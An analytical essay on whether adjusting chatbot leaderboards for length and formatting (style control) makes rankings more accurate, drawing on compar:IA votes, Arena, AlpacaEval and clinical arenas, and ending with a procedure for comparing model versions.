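Style control changes rankings without necessarily making them more accurate. AlpacaEval's length correction raised its correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, but this is weak evidence of improved accuracy because Arena's voters may like long answers too. Zilinskas and colleagues ran a harder test on votes from the French arena compar:IA, comparing its raw and adjusted rankings with benchmarks that don't depend on anyone's taste.

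### 137,000 French votes

France's Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate run the site compar:IA, which opened to the public in October 2024. About 89% of its data are in French, according to *compar:IA* (2026). The site's *From votes to a leaderboard* explains that its ranking reflects users' subjective preferences, not the accuracy of the answers.

Zilinskas and colleagues used the July 2026 data release from the site, with which Zilinskas is affiliated. They dropped ties and kept the last decisive vote in each conversation, which left 137,293 votes in French. The rankings cover the 116 models with at least 100 of these votes. About 11% of the conversations continued after the vote, so the researchers reconstructed each answer as it stood when the visitor voted. They left out later turns and hidden reasoning because visitors hadn't seen either when they voted.

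Their regression has the same form as Arena's but uses raw differences between the answers instead of relative ones, so the two sets of coefficients aren't comparable. It also covers more features, including emoji, code blocks, readability, sentence length and vocabulary variety. The researchers measured vocabulary variety as the share of distinct words in a 50-token window, averaged as the window moved through the answer. The same share calculated over the whole answer would fall as answers got longer, because words start to repeat.

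The table shows how much the odds of winning rose with a difference of one standard deviation in each feature.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
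| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

As in Arena's data, most of the estimates shrink because the features tend to occur together. With all the variables in the regression, the estimate for lists falls to about a tenth of its original size, and what remains could be chance. The last column uses only the 127,092 votes with every measurement. On those votes, the estimate for bold text was +20.4% before adding length and language, so the smaller sample doesn't explain its drop to +11.0%.

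These effects are modest. Between two equally strong models, 11.0% higher odds mean a win rate of 52.6%, or about 18 points on Arena's scale. The corresponding win rates are 52.0% for length and 53.9% for vocabulary variety.

The 8.3% for length needs careful interpretation because it depends on which other features are in the model. Length had a larger coefficient before the language features were added. One of those features, the ratio of distinct words to total words, falls as length increases, so it accounts for part of the association between length and votes. The 8.3% is also an average across answers of different lengths. One standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, compared with 6.3% among longer answers.

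The regression also needs a term for each model to separate the model's style from its strength. Without these terms, the estimates are +29.1% for bold text and +32.3% for vocabulary variety. More than half of bold text's association with winning, in log-odds, therefore comes from some models both using more bold text and winning more. The 11.0% that remains with the terms included can't come from stable differences between models, but it could still reflect content, since a model may use more bold text in responses with more content.

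### Bold text in longer conversations

Bold text had a weaker link with votes when visitors sent more than one prompt. In the full regression, it was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning the vote after a single prompt and 3.1% higher odds after two or more. For headings, the figures were 8.6% and 3.5%. The links for length and vocabulary variety changed much less, and those changes could be due to chance.

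Visitors who have watched a model handle follow-up questions may rely less on layout. Zilinskas and colleagues offer a version of this explanation, based on research showing that headings and emphasis help learners find the important parts of a text. They concede that this research doesn't predict the difference they found. A meta-analysis of 103 studies found no sign that such cues help less when learners already know more about the subject.

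The difference isn't causal evidence, because visitors chose whether to continue. Those who did may have had harder tasks, read more carefully or found the first two answers hard to tell apart. The regression may also contribute to the difference because it adds up bold phrases over a conversation, and five extra are easier to notice in one short answer than across several long ones. Vocabulary variety is a ratio and doesn't add up in this way, which fits its smaller change. To test whether visitors discount formatting, the site could add or remove it at random and compare votes after one turn and after several.

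### Large moves in rank

Controlling for formatting alone changed the ratings little, and the raw and adjusted ratings had a correlation of 0.985. Controlling for all the features lowered the correlation to 0.931 and moved 36 of the 116 models by ten ranks or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, Mistral Small 2603 fell 35, and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

The changes in rank were also large on the live site, which applies its own style control by default. Zilinskas and colleagues recorded these ranks on July 27, 2026.

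| Model | Raw rank | Style-controlled rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

Ranks exaggerate the change when scores are close. In the ranking compar:IA posted in June, only 24 points separated 10th place from 27th. In the research data, the raw and formatting-controlled ratings predicted different winners in 5.3% of battles.

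We can't validate an adjustment by counting only the moves that match our expectations. Anyone who expects GPT-5.3 to be better than Mistral Medium will find the adjusted ranking more believable, but the same adjustment moved Gemini 3.1 Pro from 11 places below the lighter Flash Lite model to 23 places below it, which looks less plausible.

### The comparison with benchmarks

Zilinskas and colleagues compared three versions of the ranking with seven benchmarks. The broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many tests, and the others cover areas such as science questions, mathematics, abstract puzzles and coding. For each benchmark, they used only models whose exact version appeared in both sources. The table gives the rank correlations, with a 95% interval for the change from formatting control.

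| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Formatting control | All features | Interval for formatting control minus raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 | −0.079 to +0.054 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 | −0.063 to +0.035 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 | −0.223 to 0.000 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 | −0.485 to +0.097 |
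| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 | −0.367 to +0.209 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 | −0.149 to +0.073 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 | −0.314 to +0.199 |

Formatting control lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, but every interval for the change includes zero. The seven results are far from independent, because they compare the same two rankings on overlapping sets of models. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, when all seven would point the same way by chance only once in 64 times. The Epoch index is the most informative benchmark, and its interval makes an improvement of more than about 0.05 unlikely. So formatting control probably didn't make the ranking of the 38 models in that comparison much more like a ranking by ability. The 38 don't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so the index can't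 show whether the largest moves on the live site were right.

Even a clear drop in correlation with ability wouldn't prove that the adjustment had removed something valuable. In an invented example, voters judge content with some error and also reward worthless formatting. Ability, error and formatting have equal variance. Formatting correlates with ability at 0.5, because the companies with the best models also train them hardest on human preferences, and the error is uncorrelated with both. The raw rating, which is the sum of all three, would correlate with ability at 0.75. A rating based on content alone, with the same error, would correlate at 0.71. Removing the formatting bias would therefore lower the correlation, because formatting happened to indicate which companies build strong models.

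An adjustment could also remove credit for clear explanations and still bring the ranking closer to the benchmarks, because benchmarks mostly reward a correct final answer. They don't test much of what people ask a chat model to do, such as writing a letter to a landlord. A model that excels at graduate-level science questions can still write a poor one.

Comparisons with another arena, LMArena, give slight evidence in the opposite direction. Formatting control raised the correlation with four LMArena rankings by 0.008 to 0.072, but the intervals for these increases also include zero. Agreement between two groups of voters would in any case be stronger evidence of shared tastes than of ability.

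*RSI Arena* offers a second, smaller test, using ten models trained by AI agents. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes, so length could have distorted the ratings substantially. Yet the models' progress on benchmarks correlated at 0.73 with the raw ratings and 0.72 with the style-controlled ones, though ten models are too few to detect a small difference.

In one comparison in *RSI Arena*, the raw ratings matched benchmark results better than the style-controlled ratings did. NVIDIA's own version of the model had a raw rating of 1,182, ahead of the best agent-trained version at 1,161. With style control, the two were level at 1,094 and 1,095. But on benchmarks, the agent-trained version had closed only 76% of the typical gap between the untrained model and NVIDIA's version. This is only one pair, and the benchmarks favored NVIDIA's version because they included only tests on which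 it clearly beat the untrained model.

Style control made little difference to the ratings in *MedArena*, which collected 1,571 preferences from 357 clinicians. Ratings with and without it correlated at 0.96. Preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804, but the coefficient for length was near zero once the regression included formatting. *MedArena* concludes from this that length adds little to perceived quality. However, the coefficient's interval was wide, and bold text and lists may have absorbed part of length's association with preference.

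### Preference and safety in clinical answers

A closer test would measure the quality of the answers that people voted on, and *Preferred, Not Safer* comes close to this. More than 736 clinicians made 26,804 blind comparisons of answers from 13 models. They also rated answers for harmlessness and accuracy on a scale from −2 to +2, where negative scores mean a clinically meaningful failure. For about 5,160 comparisons, the same clinician rated both answers.

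| Criterion | Winner rated higher | Rated equal | Winner rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

The paper emphasizes that the winner had no advantage in harmlessness in 46% of votes and no advantage in accuracy in 39%, but most of these were tied ratings. When the ratings differed, clinicians chose the less harmful answer 93% of the time and the more accurate one 97% of the time. The winners were longer on average, but they also tended to be safer. The agreement between votes and ratings may be somewhat inflated, since a clinician who liked an answer overall may have rated it generously on everything.

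The evidence across models is also weaker than the title suggests. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, while the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed in 7.2%. This is a good reason not to choose a clinical model by preference alone. But across the twelve models in the paper's main table, preference strength and the harmlessness failure rate have a correlation of only −0.06, which doesn't support the paper's claim that preferred models tend to be less safe. The models also faced different cases, and only some had to interpret heart traces and other images, where failures were very common.

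The paper's comparison of "surface" and safety signals has a similar problem. Length, clarity and completeness together explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than accuracy and harmlessness did, with a pseudo-R² of 0.588 against 0.551. But clinicians rated clarity and completeness themselves, and completeness is partly a matter of content, since an incomplete answer may leave out a necessary test. The two groups also overlap heavily, since all the measures together reached only 0.731.

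*Preferred, Not Safer* proposes an adjustment that doesn't involve style. If a clinician prefers an answer that they rated as less safe or less accurate, the method reverses their vote before calculating the ranking. This avoids having to decide whether length is a bias, but someone qualified has to rate every answer. Such ratings can also fail to identify the better answer. When Yang and colleagues had lawyers score answers against detailed criteria, the answer written to the higher standard got the better score only 54.2% of the time, compared with 66.9% when lawyers compared answers directly. However, part of the advantage of direct comparison came from length.

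### When good answers need length and structure

The main objection to style control is that it can overcorrect. A good answer to a complicated question may need several paragraphs, and a procedure is easier to follow as a numbered list. If better models write this way more often, controlling for length and formatting removes some of their real advantage from the rankings.

In the French data, the association between formatting and winning varied with the type of request and the strength of the models. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning on coding requests and 6.1% lower odds on writing requests. Their effect almost disappears when averaged over all requests, so a single coefficient misrepresents both. Lists were associated with 13.8% higher odds in battles between the lowest-rated models and 5.4% lower odds between the highest-rated ones. A shared positive coefficient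 would lower a top model's adjusted score for using lists, even though they weren't winning it votes. These breakdowns are exploratory, and the task categories come from simple keyword rules.

Vocabulary variety is even harder to classify as style. An answer that names specific drugs, laws or places will use a wider range of words than a general one. When Zilinskas and colleagues excluded capitalized words, a rough way to remove names, the estimate remained at +13.3%, but they acknowledge it may still reflect technical or topic-specific language. Their full adjustment removes the advantage regardless of its cause.

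In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six configurations of two AI models answer 24 open-ended exam questions and then grade the answers against each question's scoring standard. On a given question, longer answers tended to get higher marks (correlation 0.6 to 0.7). But configurations that wrote more overall didn't get higher marks, so Lin concludes that the graders weren't rewarding length itself. Longer answers presumably scored higher because they covered more of what the question asked for.

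A regression could easily misclassify this pattern as verbosity bias. Because longer answers score higher, it would deduct points from whichever model writes the most, even though that model had gained nothing from writing more. Arena voters have no scoring standard and may well reward length for its own sake, so the exam result shows how overcorrection could happen, not how common it is. Overcorrection has already happened in training, where Fein and colleagues found reward models that penalized wordy but correct answers.

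### Raw votes as a target

Supporters of style control can reply that raw votes are too easy to exploit. In 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, where it reached second place. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers voters had seen. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identifies 27 versions that Meta tested privately before the release, and argues that developers who can withhold poor results get inflated scores.

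Style control is only a partial fix. It reduces the reward for adding length and markdown, but the experimental Llama also relied on tone, which the usual four features don't measure. Its ranking fell when Arena's researchers added tone and emoji to the regression. Any such regression still omits other kinds of presentation, such as the streaming that changed votes on identical text at compar:IA. Style terms also can't correct for selective testing. If a developer tests 27 equally good versions and the scores have a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 10 points too high on average.

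An adjustment might be worthwhile even if it measures ability slightly worse today, provided it discourages developers from padding their next model's responses. But it could also discourage them from adding useful tables or necessary explanations if it cancelled out the votes these earned. None of these studies measured how developers respond, so it is unknown which effect is larger.

### Publishing both rankings

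Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish raw and adjusted rankings side by side and explain what the adjustment removes. This seems right given the evidence. The benchmark comparison gives no reason to replace the raw ranking, and the size of the moves gives good reason not to rely on it alone. It is also cheap, because both rankings come from the same votes. compar:IA and Arena already let readers see both, although both sites show the adjusted version first. (*RSI Arena* dates Arena's change of default to May 2025.)

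Publishing both raw and adjusted rankings may still mislead readers who assume that a model's true rank must lie between the two. If voters dislike a model's flat tone and the regression ignores tone, both ranks could understate the quality of its content. The choice of features also mattered as much as the decision to adjust for GPT-5.3, which rose 18 places in the research data with formatting control and 43 with all the features. Zilinskas and colleagues advise arenas to specify the adjustments in advance, which would prevent anyone from choosing the version that produces the ranking they prefer. Showing the change in points next to the change in rank would also help.

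Developers will probably advertise whichever rank is higher. Which ranking is more useful to a customer depends on whether users will see the answers as the model writes them or in a shorter, plainer form. When a model is 47th in one ranking and first in the other, the customer would do better to run a separate comparison in the format that users will see.

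## How much of a gain between two versions is style

The AlpacaEval leaderboard of March 2024 included three dated versions of GPT-4 whose answers differed greatly in length. Comparing their raw and length-controlled win rates can give a rough estimate of how much of each change in win rate between versions came from length. Dubois and colleagues published the win rates but not these shares, which are calculated below from their table.

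| Version | Average length in characters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 (GPT-4 0314) | 1,371 | 22.1% | 35.3% |
| June 2023 (GPT-4 0613) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% |
| November 2023 (GPT-4 1106-preview) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

### From GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo

The November version, GPT-4 Turbo, was AlpacaEval's baseline, so its win rate is 50% by definition. It beat the June version in 84.2% of comparisons and would have won an estimated 69.8% at equal length. The June version's win rate was therefore 34.2 points below the baseline's before length control and 19.8 points below it afterward, a 42% smaller gap. In log-odds, the gap fell by about 50%, from 1.67 to 0.84. Length alone can't explain the improvement, although formatting and tone may explain some of what remains.

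The experiments with concise and detailed answers provide a rough check on the regression's estimate of 50%. When Dubois and colleagues asked the June version for as much detail as possible, its raw win rate rose from 15.8% to 23.2%, which closed 28% of the gap in log-odds. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, it won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers, still more than the June version won at its usual length. This removed 73% of GPT-4 Turbo's lead in log-odds. The regression's estimate lies between these two figures, but neither instruction made the two versions' answers equal in length, and both probably changed the content too.

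GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge, so it was comparing its own answers with an older version's. Dubois and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other judges. At equal length, GPT-4 Turbo beat the June version 69.8% of the time when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, 79.5% when Claude 3 Opus was and 65.7% when Mistral Large was. Self-preference is therefore unlikely to explain the lead, since the lead was larger with a rival company's model as judge. But the choice of judge mattered almost as much as the length correction. The lead at equal length varied by 0.71 in log-odds between judges (from 0.65 to 1.36), while the correction removed 0.84. Dubois and colleagues don't give raw win rates for the other judges, so we can't calculate length's share of the gap for them.

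### An apparent decline

GPT-4 seemed to get worse between March and June 2023. Its raw win rate fell by 6.3 percentage points, and its answers became 17% shorter. At equal length, the win rate fell by 5.1 points, so length explains 19% of the decline when it is measured in percentage points. In log-odds, the decline is 0.41 raw and 0.23 at equal length, so length explains 44% of it.

The two shares differ so much because length control raised both versions' win rates, from an average of about 19% to about 33%, where the same difference in log-odds corresponds to more percentage points. The remaining log-odds difference of 0.23 equals 5.1 points at the higher win rates but would equal only 3.5 at the original ones. Log-odds are better for dividing up a change because the regression adds its terms on that scale. Even so, a claim like "44% of the decline was length" is hard to interpret without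 the scale and the win rates.

The March and June versions were also each compared with GPT-4 Turbo rather than with each other, and the difference between their win rates isn't the same as a direct comparison. Dubois and colleagues point out that their regression can predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard, which would be a better basis for comparing these versions.

A one-line request for detail reversed the apparent decline by raising the June version's raw win rate to 23.2%, slightly above the March version's 22.1% without it. The June version's length-controlled win rate was still 1.5 points lower than the March version's. The June version had probably become terser by default, and perhaps slightly worse. The March version might also have improved with the same instruction, so this doesn't show that the two were equally capable.

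Human judges can make an unchanged model appear to get worse. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that were often compared in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The increase also appeared among models whose answers stayed about the same length and in repeated votes from the same internet address, so neither longer answers nor new voters can fully explain it.

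Visitors' choices between the two models were more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. Comparing an old and a new version directly is therefore much safer than comparing approval ratings that people gave a year apart.

### Version changes in public rankings

Style control can shrink, enlarge or reverse the difference between two versions. The table shows how several pairs of successive versions ranked. The first four pairs come from the LMSYS analysis of August 2024. The last comes from Scale AI's ranking of September 2025, whose full adjustment also accounts for loading time.

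| Older version → newer version | Raw ranks | Length only | Markdown only | Full adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 → April 2024 | 16 → 11 | 14 → 8 | 8 → 8 | 11 → 9 |
| GPT-4o, May → August 2024 | 5 → 7 | 3 → 6 | 3 → 8 | 2 → 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, April → May 2024 | 11 → 10 | 16 → 8 | 21 → 13 | 18 → 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, May → early August 2024 | 10 → 2 | 8 → 2 | 13 → 2 | 10 → 2 |
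| Claude Opus 4 → Claude Opus 4.1 | 6 → 2 | 3 → 1 | 5 → 3 | 3 → 2 |

The August version of GPT-4o ranked two places below the May version in the raw ranking and four places below it after the full adjustment, so style doesn't seem to explain why the newer version did worse. Controlling for markdown alone raised the May version from 5th to 3rd but lowered the August version from 7th to 8th, which suggests that the August version used more formatting. On hard prompts, the gap narrowed from two places to one, so the direction of the adjustment depended on the prompts. A third version, ChatGPT-4o-latest, ranked first with every adjustment, so the name "GPT-4o" alone doesn't identify which model was tested.

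The May version of Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked one place above the April version before the adjustment for style and eight places above it afterward. Presentation had apparently raised the April version's rank more than the May version's. If style's share of a gain is the part that disappears with the adjustment, the share here would be negative.

GPT-4 Turbo's progress from November to April is harder to interpret. The newer version was five places ahead in the raw ranking, six with length control and two with the full adjustment, but the two versions tied with markdown control. An analyst could attribute all of the gain or none of it to style, depending on which features are controlled for.

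These ranks can also misrepresent the size of a change. After Scale AI's full adjustment, Claude Opus 4.1 was one place above Claude Opus 4, while the thinking version of Opus 4.1 was five places above the thinking version of Opus 4. Yet the gaps in points were almost identical, at 27.8 and 27.9, and each corresponds to a win rate of about 54% on the usual Elo scale. The gaps in rank differ because Scale AI ranks a model by counting only the models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Two models met that standard for Opus 4, and seven did for its thinking version.

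### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417. Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* reported that the model ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, but also noted that Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was a different model from the one people could download.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that style control lowered the experimental version of Llama 4 from second to fifth, and that the released version entered the ranking later that month in 32nd place. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, in which it gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoji. The released version was more concise, according to Digital Watch.

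LMArena responded that Meta's interpretation of the leaderboard's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and it changed its rules, as Willison recorded. *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* quotes Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel describing the model as "a chat optimized version we experimented with". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules hadn't specifically prohibited customized versions and that Meta had labeled the model experimental. But readers couldn't tell from the label that the score belonged to a model they couldn't download.

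Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on test sets and blamed uneven quality on services that were still adjusting their software. Mark Zuckerberg gave a simpler explanation for the low rank a few weeks later, saying in a podcast interview that Willison quotes that the released version "has no tuning for that at all, so it's further down".

Arena's adjustment for length and markdown lowered the experimental version by only three places, so it doesn't support attributing the whole difference between 2nd and 32nd place to style. But the adjustment omitted other aspects of presentation, and the experimental version dropped further when Arena also controlled for tone and emoji.

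The economics paper *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) used Arena votes to estimate how much people liked each model after accounting for the length, formatting, readability and tone of its answers. Among nine Meta models, the experimental Maverick ranked second, behind Llama 3.1 405B, which was released in the summer of 2024. The released Maverick ranked fifth. Most of the experimental version's apparent improvement over earlier models may therefore have come from presentation. It still ranked above the released version, which could reflect better content, other kinds of presentation or estimation error. These data don't show exactly how much of the gain was style.

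### How answers have changed across releases

Answers on Arena have become longer and much more heavily formatted. Caoui compared answers from 106,134 battles in the summer of 2024 with those from 135,634 battles in the spring and summer of 2025.

| Feature | June to August 2024 | April to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 563 | 995 |
| Average number of headings | 0.7 | 3.4 |
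| Average number of bold phrases | 6.2 | 18.0 |
| Average number of bulleted items | 5.0 | 14.5 |
| Answers with a table | 2% | 10% |
| Answers with emoji | 2% | 15% |

The average answer length rose by 77%, and formatting grew faster, with bold phrases going from about 11 to 18 per 1,000 tokens. Some of the change may come from visitors' prompts, since the share of English conversations that sought information rose from 33% to 41%. But newer models tended to write longer answers even after Caoui controlled for topic and calendar quarter. Models from xAI and Google wrote the longest answers, while Anthropic's were consistently shorter.

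Caoui also estimated how much users gained from the change in available models between July 2024 and July 2025. Giving the 2025 models the average style (length, formatting, readability and tone) of the 2024 models, while keeping their estimated capabilities, reduced the gain by 39% to 42%, depending on whether users can switch companies for each prompt. Style accounted for 29% to 32% of the gain in coding and 44% to 47% in practical advice.

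These estimates cover the whole market, not two versions of one model, and they count length as style. Caoui acknowledges that longer answers may be more complete and accurate, and ran a separate check that treats length as part of a model's intelligence. Giving every model the same style also removes users' ability to choose a style they like, so the style share includes some value from variety. The style share could also be too low, because appealing habits that the features don't measure may count as capability.

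Outputs have also grown longer outside Arena. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that average output length on benchmark questions grows about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and 5-fold for reasoning models. Output from reasoning models can include reasoning that users never see, so the 5-fold figure may be a poor measure of growth in the answers that judges read.

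Longer answers aren't necessarily better, even among recent models. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), expert reference answers averaged 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged about 2,320. Models that wrote more tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7, but GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with about 990 words. Much of the extra length consisted of headings, background and explanations of uncontested points.

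To find out whether a new version has become wordier than it needs to be, a developer can test it on questions with very short sufficient answers. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, wrote 304 such prompts, including simple factual questions, one-line coding tasks and unclear messages that call for a brief request for clarification. Their measure is:

excess length = max(0, answer length − length of the shortest sufficient answer)

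The average of the median excess lengths in the three categories varied by a factor of ten or more among 76 models. A rise in this average between two versions would be good evidence of padding, because the additional words can't be necessary. It wouldn't show whether longer answers to harder questions were also padded.

### What developers report

A release announcement can describe a change in style without measuring how much it contributed to users' preferences. For example, Caoui quotes OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.1 Instant was "warmer by default and more conversational" than its predecessor. Caoui also reports that OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after releasing GPT-5 because many users still preferred the older model's style, even though GPT-5 was more capable.

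Some developers also report adjusted results. The 2025 Olmo 3 report, for example, gives length-controlled AlpacaEval scores. An adjusted score for the new version alone doesn't show how much of the improvement was style. For a claim about progress, the most useful addition would be the previous version's adjusted score from the same judge, along with both versions' average answer lengths.

Developers should also disclose which version they tested and how many others they tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found no guarantee that a model on Arena's leaderboard matched the public version. According to Willison's *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), Arena replied that it publishes scores only for models that developers release. Willison objected that a developer could still test dozens of variants and release the highest scorer, and asked for the number of variants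 and all their scores.

### A procedure for comparing two versions

An analyst should start with the exact versions that users can access and give both the same prompts and settings. The prompts should resemble what users ask, with enough from each main category to check whether the results differ between, say, coding and advice. Judges should see each pair of responses in both orders. If the judges are AI models, at least one should come from a different developer, and people should judge a sample of the same pairs.

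All the comparisons should take place in the same period, because the increase in "both are bad" votes can affect ratings even if visitors' choices between models stay stable. Suppose the stronger of two unchanged models wins 60% of decisive votes, and a "both are bad" vote counts as half a win for each. If those votes rise from 15.5% to 23.3% and there are no ordinary ties, the gap between the models shrinks from 59 to 54 points on Arena's scale. If the comparisons must span several months, the analyst can include pairs of unchanged models for reference. Chen and colleagues used trends in other models' pairs to correct each model's results, which reduced the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points.

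The analyst starts with the raw win rate, which shows which version people prefer as they would see it, then fits a regression with length and formatting to calculate the win rate at equal style. It is best to choose the features before seeing the results and to publish their coefficients. Results with length alone and with markdown alone are also useful, since the GPT-4 Turbo example shows how much the choice of features can matter.

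The next method, comparing length-matched pairs, doesn't depend on the shape of the regression. The analyst can sample several answers per prompt from each version and pair those closest in length, ideally within about 10%. The analyst should report prompts without a close match separately. If the new version writes long answers mainly to difficult questions, dropping the unmatched prompts could remove the ones on which it improved most.

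The most direct way to test the effect of presentation is to rewrite both answers while keeping their content fixed. A program can strip the markdown without changing a word, provided the prompt doesn't need a table or code block. To remove padding, an editor shortens both answers while keeping every claim, and someone else checks that nothing important has changed. An answer that makes more claims may still be longer afterward, and that difference should remain because information is supposed to count in this test.

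Finally, people with the relevant knowledge check the claims without knowing which version made them. They mark each claim as correct or incorrect and as useful or unnecessary for the prompt. Where an answer key or a program can check correctness, it should check all the answers. These checks help determine whether the new version's extra material is better content or padding.

In an invented example, the results might look like this:

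| Comparison | New version's win rate | Lead in log-odds | Share of the lead due to style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 62% | 0.49 | – |
| Regression at equal style | 55% | 0.20 | 59% |
| Length-matched pairs | 57% | 0.28 | 42% |
| Rewrites without padding or markdown | 59% | 0.36 | 26% |

The regression attributes the highest share of the gain to style because it removes everything that accompanies length, including useful information. The rewrites keep that information and remove only the padding and formatting. Their lower share is more believable if the experts find that most of the new version's additional claims are correct and useful, and the regression's higher share is more believable if most are wrong or irrelevant.

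Each share also has sampling error, which can be large. With 1,000 decisive votes on the rewrites, a win rate of 59% has a 95% interval of about 56% to 62%. Even if the raw lead were known exactly, style's share could be anywhere from about 0% to 51%. With 10,000 votes, the range would be about 17% to 34%. When the raw lead is close to zero, the share is almost meaningless, because a tiny change in the lead can make the share enormous or negative.

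The report should therefore give the win rates before the share of the lead attributed to style. In this example, it could state that the new version wins 62% of comparisons with its original answers and 55% to 59% after the adjustments, with an interval for each figure. Style then accounts for an estimated 26% to 59% of the lead in log-odds, and the experts' checks indicate which end of that range is more plausible.
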